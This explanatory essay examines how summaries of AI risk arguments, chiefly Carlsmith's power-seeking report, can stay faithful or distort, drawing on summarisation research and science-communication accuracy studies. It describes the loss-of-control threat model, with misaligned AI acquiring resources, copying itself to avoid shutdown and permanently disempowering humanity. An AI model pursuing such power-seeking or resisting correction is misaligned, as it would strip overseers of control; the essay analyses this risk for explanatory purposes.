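# Telling faithful compression from distortion when simplifying AI risk arguments

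## The parts of an AI risk argument

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity appear at length in books, papers and reports, with definitions, caveats and numbered steps. Most people see only short versions, in news stories, videos, talks and social media posts. Every short version leaves things out, which is not a fault in itself. A short version is faithful if its readers come away with no belief that the original author would reject. It distorts the argument if they credit that author with something the author did not say. Telling which has happened requires comparing the two texts part by part, so it helps to know what the parts are.

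The most prominent of these arguments concerns loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop or correct the systems. Warnings about criminals misusing AI or about mass unemployment rest on different arguments.

### From capable systems to loss of control

In outline, the argument has four steps. Developers build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends their developers or users did not intend. The misaligned systems gain power, because power is useful for almost any goal. People then cannot take the power back.

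Each of those steps uses ordinary words in a restricted sense. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines these senses with unusual care in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a developer wants an AI system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudged a share price, that is a failure of competence rather than misalignment. Carlsmith compares this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

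An AI system can be misaligned without threatening human control. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to acquire more computing power or prevent engineers from replacing it, so the engineers can fix the problem.

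The step from misalignment to power is therefore a separate claim that needs its own support. That support is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any objective will do better at it if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and prevents others from changing its objective. A system that can plan and understands its situation could act on this. Carlsmith points to an early experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The rewards depended only on seeing or staying unseen, but both teams learned strategies that relied on taking control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith gives this result limited weight because it is unclear how much planning the players did. Carlsmith also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could fail for some systems, and lists it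 among the places where the whole argument might mislead.

The last step, that people cannot take the power back, is a separate claim. If a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, people have kept control. If the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, the problem is much harder to correct. Popular usage blurs this distinction. The Associated Press explainer *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026) defines an AI agent that "goes rogue" as one that has acted beyond the task it was asked to perform. An agent that oversteps its task and is switched off an hour later has gone rogue by that definition, but it has not escaped human control in the sense that matters to Carlsmith.

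*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version of the risk argument that includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. Carlsmith discusses rapid self-improvement but does not assume it, and holds that serious risk can arise without it. A short text that includes an intelligence explosion may therefore be faithful to the 2025 paper's version but misrepresent Carlsmith's.

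### Six premises

Carlsmith's report is a good example because it has an explicit structure, with numbered steps, defined terms and stated doubts. It dates from April 2021, and its estimates should not be read as current. By May 2022 Carlsmith had already added a note raising the overall probability. In November 2025 Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character.

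Without the probabilities that Carlsmith attaches to them, the six premises are these. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining and keeping power would do for them.
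2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact: say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
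5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. The third is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can build a safe one. Carlsmith thinks this premise is somewhat more likely to be false than true, even if the first two hold. The fifth is about humanity's position relative to AI systems in general, so either a single dominant system or many competing ones could make it true.

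Even careful readers have had trouble with the sixth premise. Swoboda and colleagues, citing a 2024 version of Carlsmith's work, write that he offers no definition of existential risk and focuses on scenarios that end in human extinction. The 2021 report defines existential catastrophe in its first sentence as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and returns to the definition in a later section. It treats extinction as one possible route to disempowerment, and Carlsmith adds that AI systems might gain most of their power peacefully, for instance by selling useful goods and services. If humanity survived but had no say over its future, that would satisfy the sixth premise as Carlsmith understands it.

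Simplified versions can also misstate how the premises relate to the conclusion. The premises are meant to be enough for catastrophe if all of them hold, but Carlsmith states that catastrophe could also happen if some of them were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, instead introduces the premises as six events that "would need to happen". A reader who trusts that wording and finds a good objection to the second premise will think the danger is gone, whereas Carlsmith would say only that it is smaller.

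A short version need not keep all six premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith cuts the argument to three: such systems become feasible, the aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. This version drops the premise about incentives, and Carlsmith adjusts the probability of the next premise to compensate. Such changes do no harm if the reteller discloses them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that sets Carlsmith's premises beside the review's own reworded claims, and notes that the two are closely related but not identical. Even a one-sentence version can be fair. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, describes the concern as being that artificial agents "may be power-seeking" and may permanently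 and catastrophically disempower humanity in the process. This description omits the steps but keeps the uncertainty, the mechanism and the outcome.

### Seven kinds of part

An argument contains more than premises. The table lists its other parts, with an example of each from Carlsmith's report and the fault each part is most prone to.

| Part | What it is | Example in Carlsmith | What a reteller can do to it |
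|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A claim on which the conclusion rests | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | Merge it with a premise of another argument, or add a motive to it |
| Condition | A supposition under which a claim holds | Each premise supposes the earlier ones | Collapse it, so that "if A, then B" becomes "B" |
| Hedge | Wording that limits how strongly, how widely or on whose authority a claim is made | "My current view is" | Drop it |
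| Estimate | A number for how likely something is | An overall probability of catastrophe | Quote it without its hedges and conditions |
| Date | A time by which something may happen | "By 2070" | Add one, move it, or turn a horizon into a prediction |
| Illustration | A concrete case that helps readers grasp a general claim | Chimpanzees and humans | Put it in place of the general claim |
| Conclusion | What the argument is supposed to establish | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Swap it for a different outcome, or merge it with another argument's conclusion |

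Hedges and conditions are easy to confuse because both weaken a claim. A hedge expresses how confident the speaker is, while a condition states what the outcome depends on, usually something people could change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. It says loss of control depends on two conditions, how carefully developers train a model and how well they can look inside it. A reteller could keep every "might" in that passage and still lose its point by leaving out those conditions.

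Hedges often appear far from the claims they qualify. Near the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". That sentence applies to thousands of words, so a journalist can quote a later line accurately and in full and still drop the hedge. Carlsmith's estimates can lose their hedge in the same way. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but that request is too long to fit into a headline alongside a number.

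Dates can also mislead, when a summary treats the end of a time window as a predicted date. "Carlsmith thinks this could happen by 2070" is a fair summary, but "Carlsmith predicts that AI will take over in 2070" makes this mistake. Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they, or their children, could expect to see the claims proved right or wrong, and he notes that the main arguments do not require AI development to follow any particular timetable.

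Some AI risk arguments use chimpanzees as an illustration. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, more because of intelligence than strength, so humans should hesitate to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no hand in steering human evolution, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build. The comparison is the weakest part of the case. Explainers that present only the comparison leave out the stronger parts, and so do critics who refute it and stop there.

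The table does not list motives separately because Carlsmith's argument does not depend on any special motive. According to a footnote, an AI system need not hate humans to harm them; it is enough that humans stand in the way of its objectives. Saying that machines "want revenge" or "despise" people therefore adds a claim to the premises.

### Who retells these arguments

Journalists retell AI risk arguments to report news, video makers to explain them, campaigners to win support for a policy, and critics to rebut them. Critics can retell them as faithfully as anyone else. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told a newspaper in 2024 that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others think AI systems "could actually get out of control and destroy humanity". Mitchell called this very unlikely, but she kept the "could" and said whose view it was. UW News'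 *Q&A* (2026), from the University of Washington, is less faithful. It introduces a departing Anthropic employee's post about what AI developers believe, and then refers to "Terminator-esque claims". The robots and the hostile machine come from the film, and the quoted post mentions neither.

That post was part of a burst of warnings that made accuracy more pressing. In the second week of September 2026, several Anthropic researchers wrote publicly that AI could kill everyone, and that Saturday Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Monday the warnings led the evening news. Bonilla (2026), writing for a conservative media-monitoring site unsympathetic to the warnings, called them the "consensus top story" on the three American networks in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*.

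Many people encountered these statements second- or third-hand. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted the researchers' posts at length for the news site Axios and urged members of Congress to take note. About an hour and a half later, Raw Story published *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), which retold the Axios article. Within days of Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, summarised it fairly enough as a case for slowing down with a three-part plan, then disputed that the industry should regulate itself.

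Three outlets described the public's reaction differently, though they appear to have covered the same Politico poll. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) put the figure at 63% and used the word "fear". Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Seeing a moderate risk is different from being terrified, and a politician who wants to know what voters think would do well to check the poll itself.

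YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

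## What makes a shorter version faithful

"Terrified" is clearly the wrong word for poll respondents who saw a moderate risk, but a general rule for faithful summaries is harder to state. A news story can give a false idea of a report even when it copies sentences word for word, and a summary can include a strictly false sentence without misleading anyone.

A shorter version is a compression of its source if it is faithful in the sense already given, and a distortion if it isn't. This depends on what readers come to believe about the source rather than about the world. Someone who reads a summary of Carlsmith's report and concludes that AI is harmless may simply disagree with him. But if the summary leads them to believe, falsely, that Carlsmith thinks catastrophe is certain, it has distorted his report.

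### Omission, substitution and addition

A short version can differ from its source by leaving out a claim (omission), replacing one (substitution) or adding one (addition). *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022), a study of how computer systems and datasets simplify sentences, uses the same three categories for errors but calls them deletion, substitution and insertion.

Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain kind. A writer simplifying this premise could omit "by 2070", replace it with "by 2040", or add a claim that an army will build the first such system.

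These errors affect two different measures. Precision is the share of the short version's content that also appears in the source, and recall is the share of the source's content that the short version keeps. A one-page summary of a long report will have low recall. Being short lowers its precision much less, because cutting material does not require adding any.

The three labels describe edits to a text, but an edit can affect readers in a way that its label does not suggest. Deleting "may" from "AI systems may seek power" only omits a word, but it leaves readers with a stronger claim. Counting edits therefore will not show whether a shorter version is faithful. Three other tests are more promising, although each fails on some cases.

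### Does every sentence follow from the source?

The most mechanical test is to check whether each sentence of a summary follows from the source. Researchers who evaluate AI-written summaries mostly work this way. In the framework of *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), human readers judge whether a source supports a statement. Under the stricter wording in *Averaging Bias* (2026), an evaluator may accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and must reject the sentence when in doubt.

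Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define faithfulness in terms of logical implication. A summary sentence is supported if the source document implies it, and it contradicts the document if the document implies that it is false. They call it fabricated if the document implies neither and the sentence does not follow even when knowledge of the outside world is added. They found that about 6% of the sentences in summaries by leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, were unfaithful by this standard.

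The remaining sentences follow from D and E together but not from D alone. In one example, a news story mentioned that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had six green jackets by 1986, and a summary credited him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will see that this follows, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other people could search the story and never find it. On average across the models, about 9% of summary sentences were of this kind. So even a sentence-by-sentence check depends on what the checker already knows.

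The test is still worth running, because it catches most inventions. For example, it would catch a retelling that gave Carlsmith's AI systems a desire for revenge. But it isn't enough, because people can misreport a text using only sentences copied from it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked human readers to examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles, using only text extracted from the articles. The readers found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

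One article, about Mount Everest, began by noting that most climbers who attempt the mountain never reach the top but do leave their trash behind. "That's why", it continued, a team from the Indian army planned to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system kept the sentence about failed climbers and dropped the one about trash, so the army seemed to be cleaning the mountain because few people reach the summit. Another system spliced fragments together in a way that suggested 200 climbers had died while picking up litter, when they had actually died trying to climb the peak.

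The 30.3% figure overstates how often excerpts mislead readers. About half of the faulty summaries contained a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to, which is more likely to puzzle readers than mislead them. The Everest summaries are worse, but a strict evaluator who read them as continuous prose could reject them because the joined text no longer follows from the article. The strongest evidence against the test is the 4.9% of summaries that misled people despite having neither kind of defect. For example, two readers objected to a summary of a story about an eating contest because it could suggest that some football players and professional wrestlers had won and had eaten 13 pounds of steak.

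Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build, could cause the same problem. If an explainer quoted it exactly and attributed it to him, most readers would assume he believes it, although he leans towards thinking it false.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice explained how true sentences can have this effect. He separated what a speaker says from what the speaker "implicates", meaning what listeners can work out by assuming the speaker is cooperative. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a letter about a pupil, Mr. X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher praises Mr. X's English and his regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing else. The employer will conclude that Mr. X is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with anything good to say about his philosophy would have included it.

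Suppose the teacher had written two pages praising Mr. X's philosophy, and a secretary passed on only the lines about English and attendance. Every sentence in the secretary's version follows from the letter, but the employer would believe the opposite of what the teacher thinks.

An omission can distort an argument because readers expect a summary to contain the main points. If it mentions no doubts, they assume the author had none worth mentioning. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature, something implied but not stated, by adding a clause, so this kind of distortion is easy to fix. For example, "Carlsmith sets out six premises, not all of which he finds likely" is only a few words longer than the misleading version.

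Small additions can work in the same way. Grice imagined someone saying that a friend who had started working at a bank "hasn't been to prison yet". In an explainer, the sentence "AI systems have not taken control yet" may follow from a source that reports no takeover, but "yet" suggests that the source's author expects one.

### Would the author accept it?

Authors know what they meant, so it seems natural to ask them whether a shorter version is faithful. The teacher would have rejected the secretary's version at once. Debaters have a similar standard in the Ideological Turing Test, Bryan Caplan's term. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* describes the exercise as presenting an opponent's views as persuasively as the opponent could.

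An author may approve of a shorter version because it is persuasive, even if it is inaccurate. A researcher who wrote "may" to satisfy a cautious referee might read "will" in a newspaper and feel understood. The newspaper would have described the researcher's private opinion correctly, but a reader who looked up the paper would not find that claim in it.

"Steelmanning" has the same effect. Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, defines it as addressing the best form of someone's argument, "even if it’s not the one they presented", and considers it useful only occasionally. The reply quoted above takes the opposite view. Whether or not steelmanning is useful in debates, a steelman does not belong in a report of what somebody argued, even if the author likes it, because it credits the source with reasoning that the source lacks.

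Authors also change their minds. After Carlsmith raised his overall probability of catastrophe, he could reasonably have approved a summary that gave the higher figure as his own, but that summary would have been wrong about what he wrote in April 2021.

The test can also fail in the other direction, when an author rejects a summary that is accurate but makes a gap in the argument easy to see. Requiring approval would let any author veto how critics describe their work. An author's complaint is still useful evidence. If Carlsmith can point to a passage where he rejects a claim the summary attributes to him, the summary is unfaithful, but his annoyance alone wouldn't show that.

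### What do readers come away believing?

The secretary's letter and the newspaper's "will" both mislead readers about the source. A more direct test is therefore whether a typical reader comes away with any belief that the source contradicts. This test handles the cases above well. The employer ends up with a belief about Mr. X that the teacher's letter contradicts, even though each sentence in the secretary's version was true, and even if the teacher might have approved it.

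Readers can misread anything, so a false belief should count against a short version only if the same reader would have avoided it by reading the source with care. Suppose a summary of Carlsmith's report keeps every hedge and states plainly that an AI system need not hate anyone to do harm. Some people who have seen the *Terminator* films will still finish it picturing vengeful robots. It would be unfair to blame the summary, because they would probably picture the same robots after reading the whole report.

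It is also hard to say who the typical reader is. Ding and colleagues criticise Rashkin's framework for relying on an idealised "generic hearer", when real readers differ in what they know and how they interpret a sentence. One summary in their collection stated that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The date belongs to the protests, but a careful reader could attach it to the relocation, which the source does not date to 2007. It seems reasonable to hold a writer responsible for any reading that a sensible person could reach, especially when moving two words would rule it out.

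Another problem is that the test as worded covers only beliefs that the source *contradicts*, so it misses claims that the source doesn't address. Suppose an explainer reports that Carlsmith expects the first dangerous system in 2041. Nothing in Carlsmith's report contradicts that year, since he gives only the end of a period, 2070, but the explainer has still made it up. We can close this gap by asking what readers would attribute to the source. In this case, they would wrongly believe that Carlsmith had named 2041.

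### Strictly false sentences that mislead nobody

If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false, but few people would object. The linguist Peter Lasersohn, who built a theory around such sentences in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), observed that people will also accept "The townspeople are asleep" even if a few of them are awake.

Lasersohn concludes that "the townspeople are asleep" means that all of them are, not just most, so it is strictly false if a few are awake, even though speakers can acceptably say it. His evidence is that "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds like a contradiction, but stops sounding like one if "the townspeople" is replaced with "more-or-less all the townspeople". On his account, each expression has a "halo" of things that differ from its strict meaning only in ways that people can ignore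 in the circumstances. For example, the halo of "three o'clock" includes times a few seconds either side. Words such as "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" shrink the halo.

The size of the halo depends on what people need to know. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can ignore a few insomniacs at home, but not the same number of lookouts. He concludes that a sentence should be "close enough not to obscure pragmatically relevant details or distinctions".

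The same standard applies to retellings. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the permanent disempowerment of *nearly all* of humanity. Shortening this to "humanity" obscures nothing in an article about whether people could lose control of AI. An article about whether a small group could use AI to rule everyone else needs "nearly all", because the exceptions are its subject. "Every human being" would be wrong in either article. Similarly, "about two-thirds" fairly reports a poll result of 63%, unless the question is whether a proposal has the two-thirds majority it needs to pass.

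Lasersohn treats small falsehoods as tolerable, but the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that some falsehoods help. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, gives the example of diagrams of Kepler's first law, which says that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse. The diagrams usually show an ellipse much longer than it is wide, though the real orbit is so close to a circle that an accurate drawing would hide the point of the lesson. Biologists likewise model populations as infinite to remove the effects of chance and study other influences on how genes spread. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, quote Elgin's definition of a "felicitous falsehood" as an inaccurate representation "whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". Its epistemic function is, roughly, the understanding it is there to provide.

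Asking people to imagine one AI system with one simple goal is a device of this sort. Real systems may not look like this, but the picture makes it easy to see why money and computing power would be useful for almost any goal. The same picture would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the danger requires a single dominant system, since Carlsmith's argument also covers many competing ones. Elgin similarly argues that a scientific model can be illuminating for one purpose and misleading for another.

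A campaigner might argue that if false sentences can be faithful, then "AI will kill everyone by 2030" could be a useful falsehood too, because it gets people to pay attention.

Lasersohn answers a version of this objection in a footnote. We can say that Mary arrived at three when she arrived a few seconds later, or that the townspeople are asleep when a few are awake, because the exact truth would burden the listener with superfluous detail. If Mary arrived several hours late, or half the town is awake, the detail is no longer superfluous and leaving it out is not excusable. Someone reading a warning about AI wants to know whether its author thinks the disaster is possible or certain, and how soon it might come, so a writer cannot round off either one.

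Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, sets limits that are just as strict. She denies that anyone should believe felicitous falsehoods. Scientists know that their models are inaccurate, and she thinks they are entitled to use them only where the inaccuracy does not matter. She adds that approximate and partial truths are "not freely exportable" from one context to another. She also counts only cognitive benefits, such as understanding how gases behave, so getting people to sign a petition would not count, though it may be a worthy aim.

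These replies defeat the campaigner, but they set a condition that is harder for explainers to meet than for scientists. A biologist learns during training that no population is infinite, whereas most people who watch a video about AI haven't been taught which parts of it to take literally. Elgin concludes from the success of inaccurate models that a claim need not be true to be acceptable in science. Frigg and Nguyen disagree, and hold that science can keep truth as a requirement if people stop reading models literally. For explainers, both views lead to the same advice, which is to signal to the audience when something is simplified, and a word like "imagine" or "roughly" is often enough.

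### Fidelity and truth

A summary can be faithful even if the argument it summarises is wrong. Suppose an essay argues that AI can never be dangerous because people can always unplug it. This is a poor argument, since a system may already have copied itself elsewhere, but a summary that attributes it to the essay is still faithful. Changing the reason to "people can usually unplug it, provided they notice in time" would improve the argument but make the summary unfaithful, because readers would think the essay was more cautious than it is.

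*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) makes the same distinction, with one category for statements that contradict the source and another for statements that contradict general knowledge.

There is more disagreement about whether true additions are acceptable. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what AI systems added to summaries was true, and argued that such additions can give readers useful background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by contrast, reports that over 90% of the added material was wrong. Both papers tested systems that are now several years out of date, so neither result is a guide to current ones.

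Cao and colleagues are right that background can help. Someone reading about Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is better off knowing that he later raised it. But readers need to be able to tell what the source said from what the summary added. "In 2021 Carlsmith gave one figure, and a year later he raised it" keeps the two apart. If a summary silently replaces the old figure with the new one, readers get a more current number but a false belief about the 2021 report. The source also becomes harder to criticise, because anyone who relies on the summary won't know the original estimate existed.

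A critic who thinks an argument depends on an unstated assumption should likewise say so, rather than write the assumption into the summary as though the author had stated it.

### A working test

The most defensible test is a corrected version of the one about readers. A short version is faithful if careful non-specialists who read only that version would not attribute to the source any claim it doesn't support, apart from differences too small to matter for the question at hand.

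To apply it, a checker lists what such readers would take the source to claim, including anything the wording only implies. The checker then looks for each claim in the source, along with its hedges and conditions. If something is missing or different, the checker decides whether the difference matters.

"Carlsmith predicts that AI will take over in 2070" is unfaithful because readers would think he expects a takeover and has named a year for it. His report supports neither claim, and both matter to anyone deciding how worried to be. "Carlsmith argues that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity this century" is less specific about the date than the report and omits "nearly all", but it is faithful enough for most purposes.

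Checking whether each sentence follows from the source is still a good way to find problems quickly, and asking the author can help when a passage is unclear, but neither can settle whether the shorter version is faithful.

The test relies heavily on judgement. A checker can only estimate what other people will believe after reading a text, which is one reason researchers who measure accuracy have several people apply the same written rules and compare their answers. A detail that one reader can ignore may also be essential to another. The test does not show whether the source is right, whether the reteller chose the most important parts, or whether a distortion was deliberate.

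It also assumes that the source has a settled meaning. Ding and colleagues first removed self-contradictory documents from their collection. People who retell arguments about AI cannot do that, and when an author has made conflicting claims, reporting both is most faithful.

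## How science communication researchers code accuracy

To measure the accuracy of science news, researchers have several people compare each story with the research behind it, using the same written rules. Most of this work is about medicine, where readers who believe an exaggerated story may change what they eat or stop taking a drug.

### How a coding study works

The researchers first pair each news story with the paper it reports on. They then write a coding scheme, a set of rules for sorting statements into categories. For example, they might classify "coffee causes insomnia" as a causal claim, but not "coffee drinkers sleep less". Coders apply the rules to both texts in each pair, and the researchers count how often the story falls into a different category from the paper. Two coders classify at least some of the texts without seeing each other's answers.

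If the coders often disagree, the results depend on who did the coding. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that both coders put in the same category, but it flatters them, because two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

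Suppose two coders read 100 news stories about AI warnings and decide whether each one states the danger more strongly than its source. Both answer yes for 20 stories and no for 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to ten of them. They agree on 80% of the stories. But each coder said yes 30 times, so by chance they would both say yes to 9% of the stories (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for a total chance agreement of 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

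Percent agreement is most misleading when a category is rare. If two coders check 100 stories for exaggeration, they might both say no to 90, both say yes to two, and disagree on the other eight, with each coder saying yes to four. They agree on 92% of the stories, but chance alone would produce almost 89% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.29. They agree on just two of the ten stories that either of them thought exaggerated.

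Even a high kappa shows only that the coders are consistent. Two people who misunderstand a rule in the same way will agree perfectly.

### Counting errors

The oldest approach is to send people the news stories about themselves and ask what is wrong. Chang (2013), in *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實*, a project on the accuracy of science news in Taiwan, traces it to a 1936 study of general news. James Tankard and Michael Ryan applied it to science in 1974, using stories from 20 newspapers. They surveyed 193 scientists and distinguished 42 kinds of error, according to Guthrie (1992), in *Attitudes of Oak Ridge (Martin Marietta Energy Systems, Inc.) Scientists and Engineers*. The errors ranged from leaving out the research method to misspelling a name.

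Chang reports that only 8.8% of the scientists called the story about their research free of errors. The most common complaints were that the story left out relevant information about methods (35.2%) or results (33.7%), and 21.8% thought it overstated causal links.

The 8.8% figure is a poor measure of how many stories misled readers, because a story with one misspelled name fails the test, as does one that reverses the paper's conclusion. The result also varies widely between surveys. Two years later, D. Lynn Pulford asked scientists the same question about stories in nine Texas newspapers, and 29.4% found no errors.

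Scientists' general impressions are even harsher. Guthrie notes that in Tankard and Ryan's survey, 82.4% agreed that headlines on science stories are often misleading, but only 30.6% identified a misleading headline when they assessed coverage of their own research. Anyone who wants to know how well journalists report AI research should therefore ask researchers about particular stories.

A researcher and a journalist may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Tillinghast, in *Newspaper Errors*, observes that people cited in newspaper articles find at least one mistake in about half of them, but that reporters dispute most of these claims. Many of the supposed errors look more like differences of opinion. Carsten and Illman (2002), in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing*, found that many of scientists' comments concerned completeness or style, and that researchers had not agreed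 on how to code them.

The sociologist Eleanor Singer avoided this problem by comparing the texts herself instead of asking the scientists. With a colleague, she monitored fifteen American newspapers, magazines and broadcasters for four months in 1984, and some of them for four weeks in 1960. From a random sample of 1,275 stories about hazards, they picked out those that cited a published research report and checked each against the report. Singer and Endreny (1994) found in *Reporting on Risk* that two-fifths of these stories contained at least one statement that differed substantially from the research. For example, NBC News told viewers about a study of 133 men who had suffered massive heart attacks while exercising, when only nine of them had done so.

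In an earlier account of the work, *A Question of Accuracy* (1990), Singer concluded that most reports introduced some error of omission, emphasis or fact. Chang puts the share with no errors at 7.1%. So about 93% of the stories were faulty if every omission and shift of emphasis counts, but only about 40% were if only substantially different statements count. The second figure is more useful for judging faithfulness, since every short version omits something.

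In Chang's own study, coders checked details that anybody can verify, such as who took part in the research, when, where and how, while scientists judged misinterpretations, such as speculation that a journalist had presented as fact. This division is sensible because an outsider can spot a wrong date as easily as the author can, but may not know the subject well enough to see that a conclusion goes too far.

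### Ranking the strength of claims

Ranking claims by strength shows whether a news story made its source sound stronger or weaker, which a list of errors does not. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used this method on 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the original papers and 668 news stories. Comparing the three let the researchers see whether an exaggeration began with the journalist or the university.

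Their best-known ranking is for causal claims. Many health studies find only a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together. If wine drinkers get more cancer, wine may be the cause, or wine drinkers may differ from other people in some other way. The coders placed each statement about such a study on a seven-point scale:

1. It says nothing about a relation.
2. It says that there is no relation.
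3. It describes a correlation: wine "is associated with" cancer.
4. It is ambiguous: wine is "linked to" cancer.
5. It says that wine "might increase" the risk of cancer.
6. It says that wine "can increase" the risk.
7. It says that wine "increases" the risk.

They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than the paper's. They took the main claim of a release or story from its title and first two sentences, because journalists put the most important points first. For papers, they used the abstract and discussion. If a text made both a weaker and a stronger claim, they coded the stronger one.

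The researchers ranked advice on four levels: none, implicit, explicit but addressed to someone other than the public (such as doctors), and explicit and addressed to the reader. For research on animals or cells, they recorded whether the text made clear that the subjects were not human, implied that they were human, or described the results as if they came from people. A text about a study of pregnant rats would be in the last category if it referred to "a pregnant woman's stress".

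| Kind of claim | Releases compared | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 213 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 182 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals or cells | 105 | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These percentages are easy to misreport. The 40% for advice means 85 of the 213 releases for which the release, the paper or a news story gave advice. Those 85 are 18% of all 462 releases. The paper's abstract gives the 462 and the 40% but not the 213, so a journalist who read only the abstract could easily report the 40% as a share of all 462.

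The paper also reports that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 20 times higher when the press release had exaggerated. Such news was about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate, not 20 times, because odds divide the number of stories that exaggerated by the number that did not. A rate of 81% is therefore odds of about 4.3 to 1, and a rate of 18% is odds of about 0.2 to 1.

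The results suggest that journalists often repeat exaggerations they find in university press releases, but do not prove it, since a journalist who never saw the release might have exaggerated the same paper in the same way. Still, the pattern is strong enough that it is a mistake to blame the journalist first. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually approve the press releases about their work. A fair check of an AI news story should likewise include the original author's posts and publicity, which may already make stronger claims than the paper or essay behind them.

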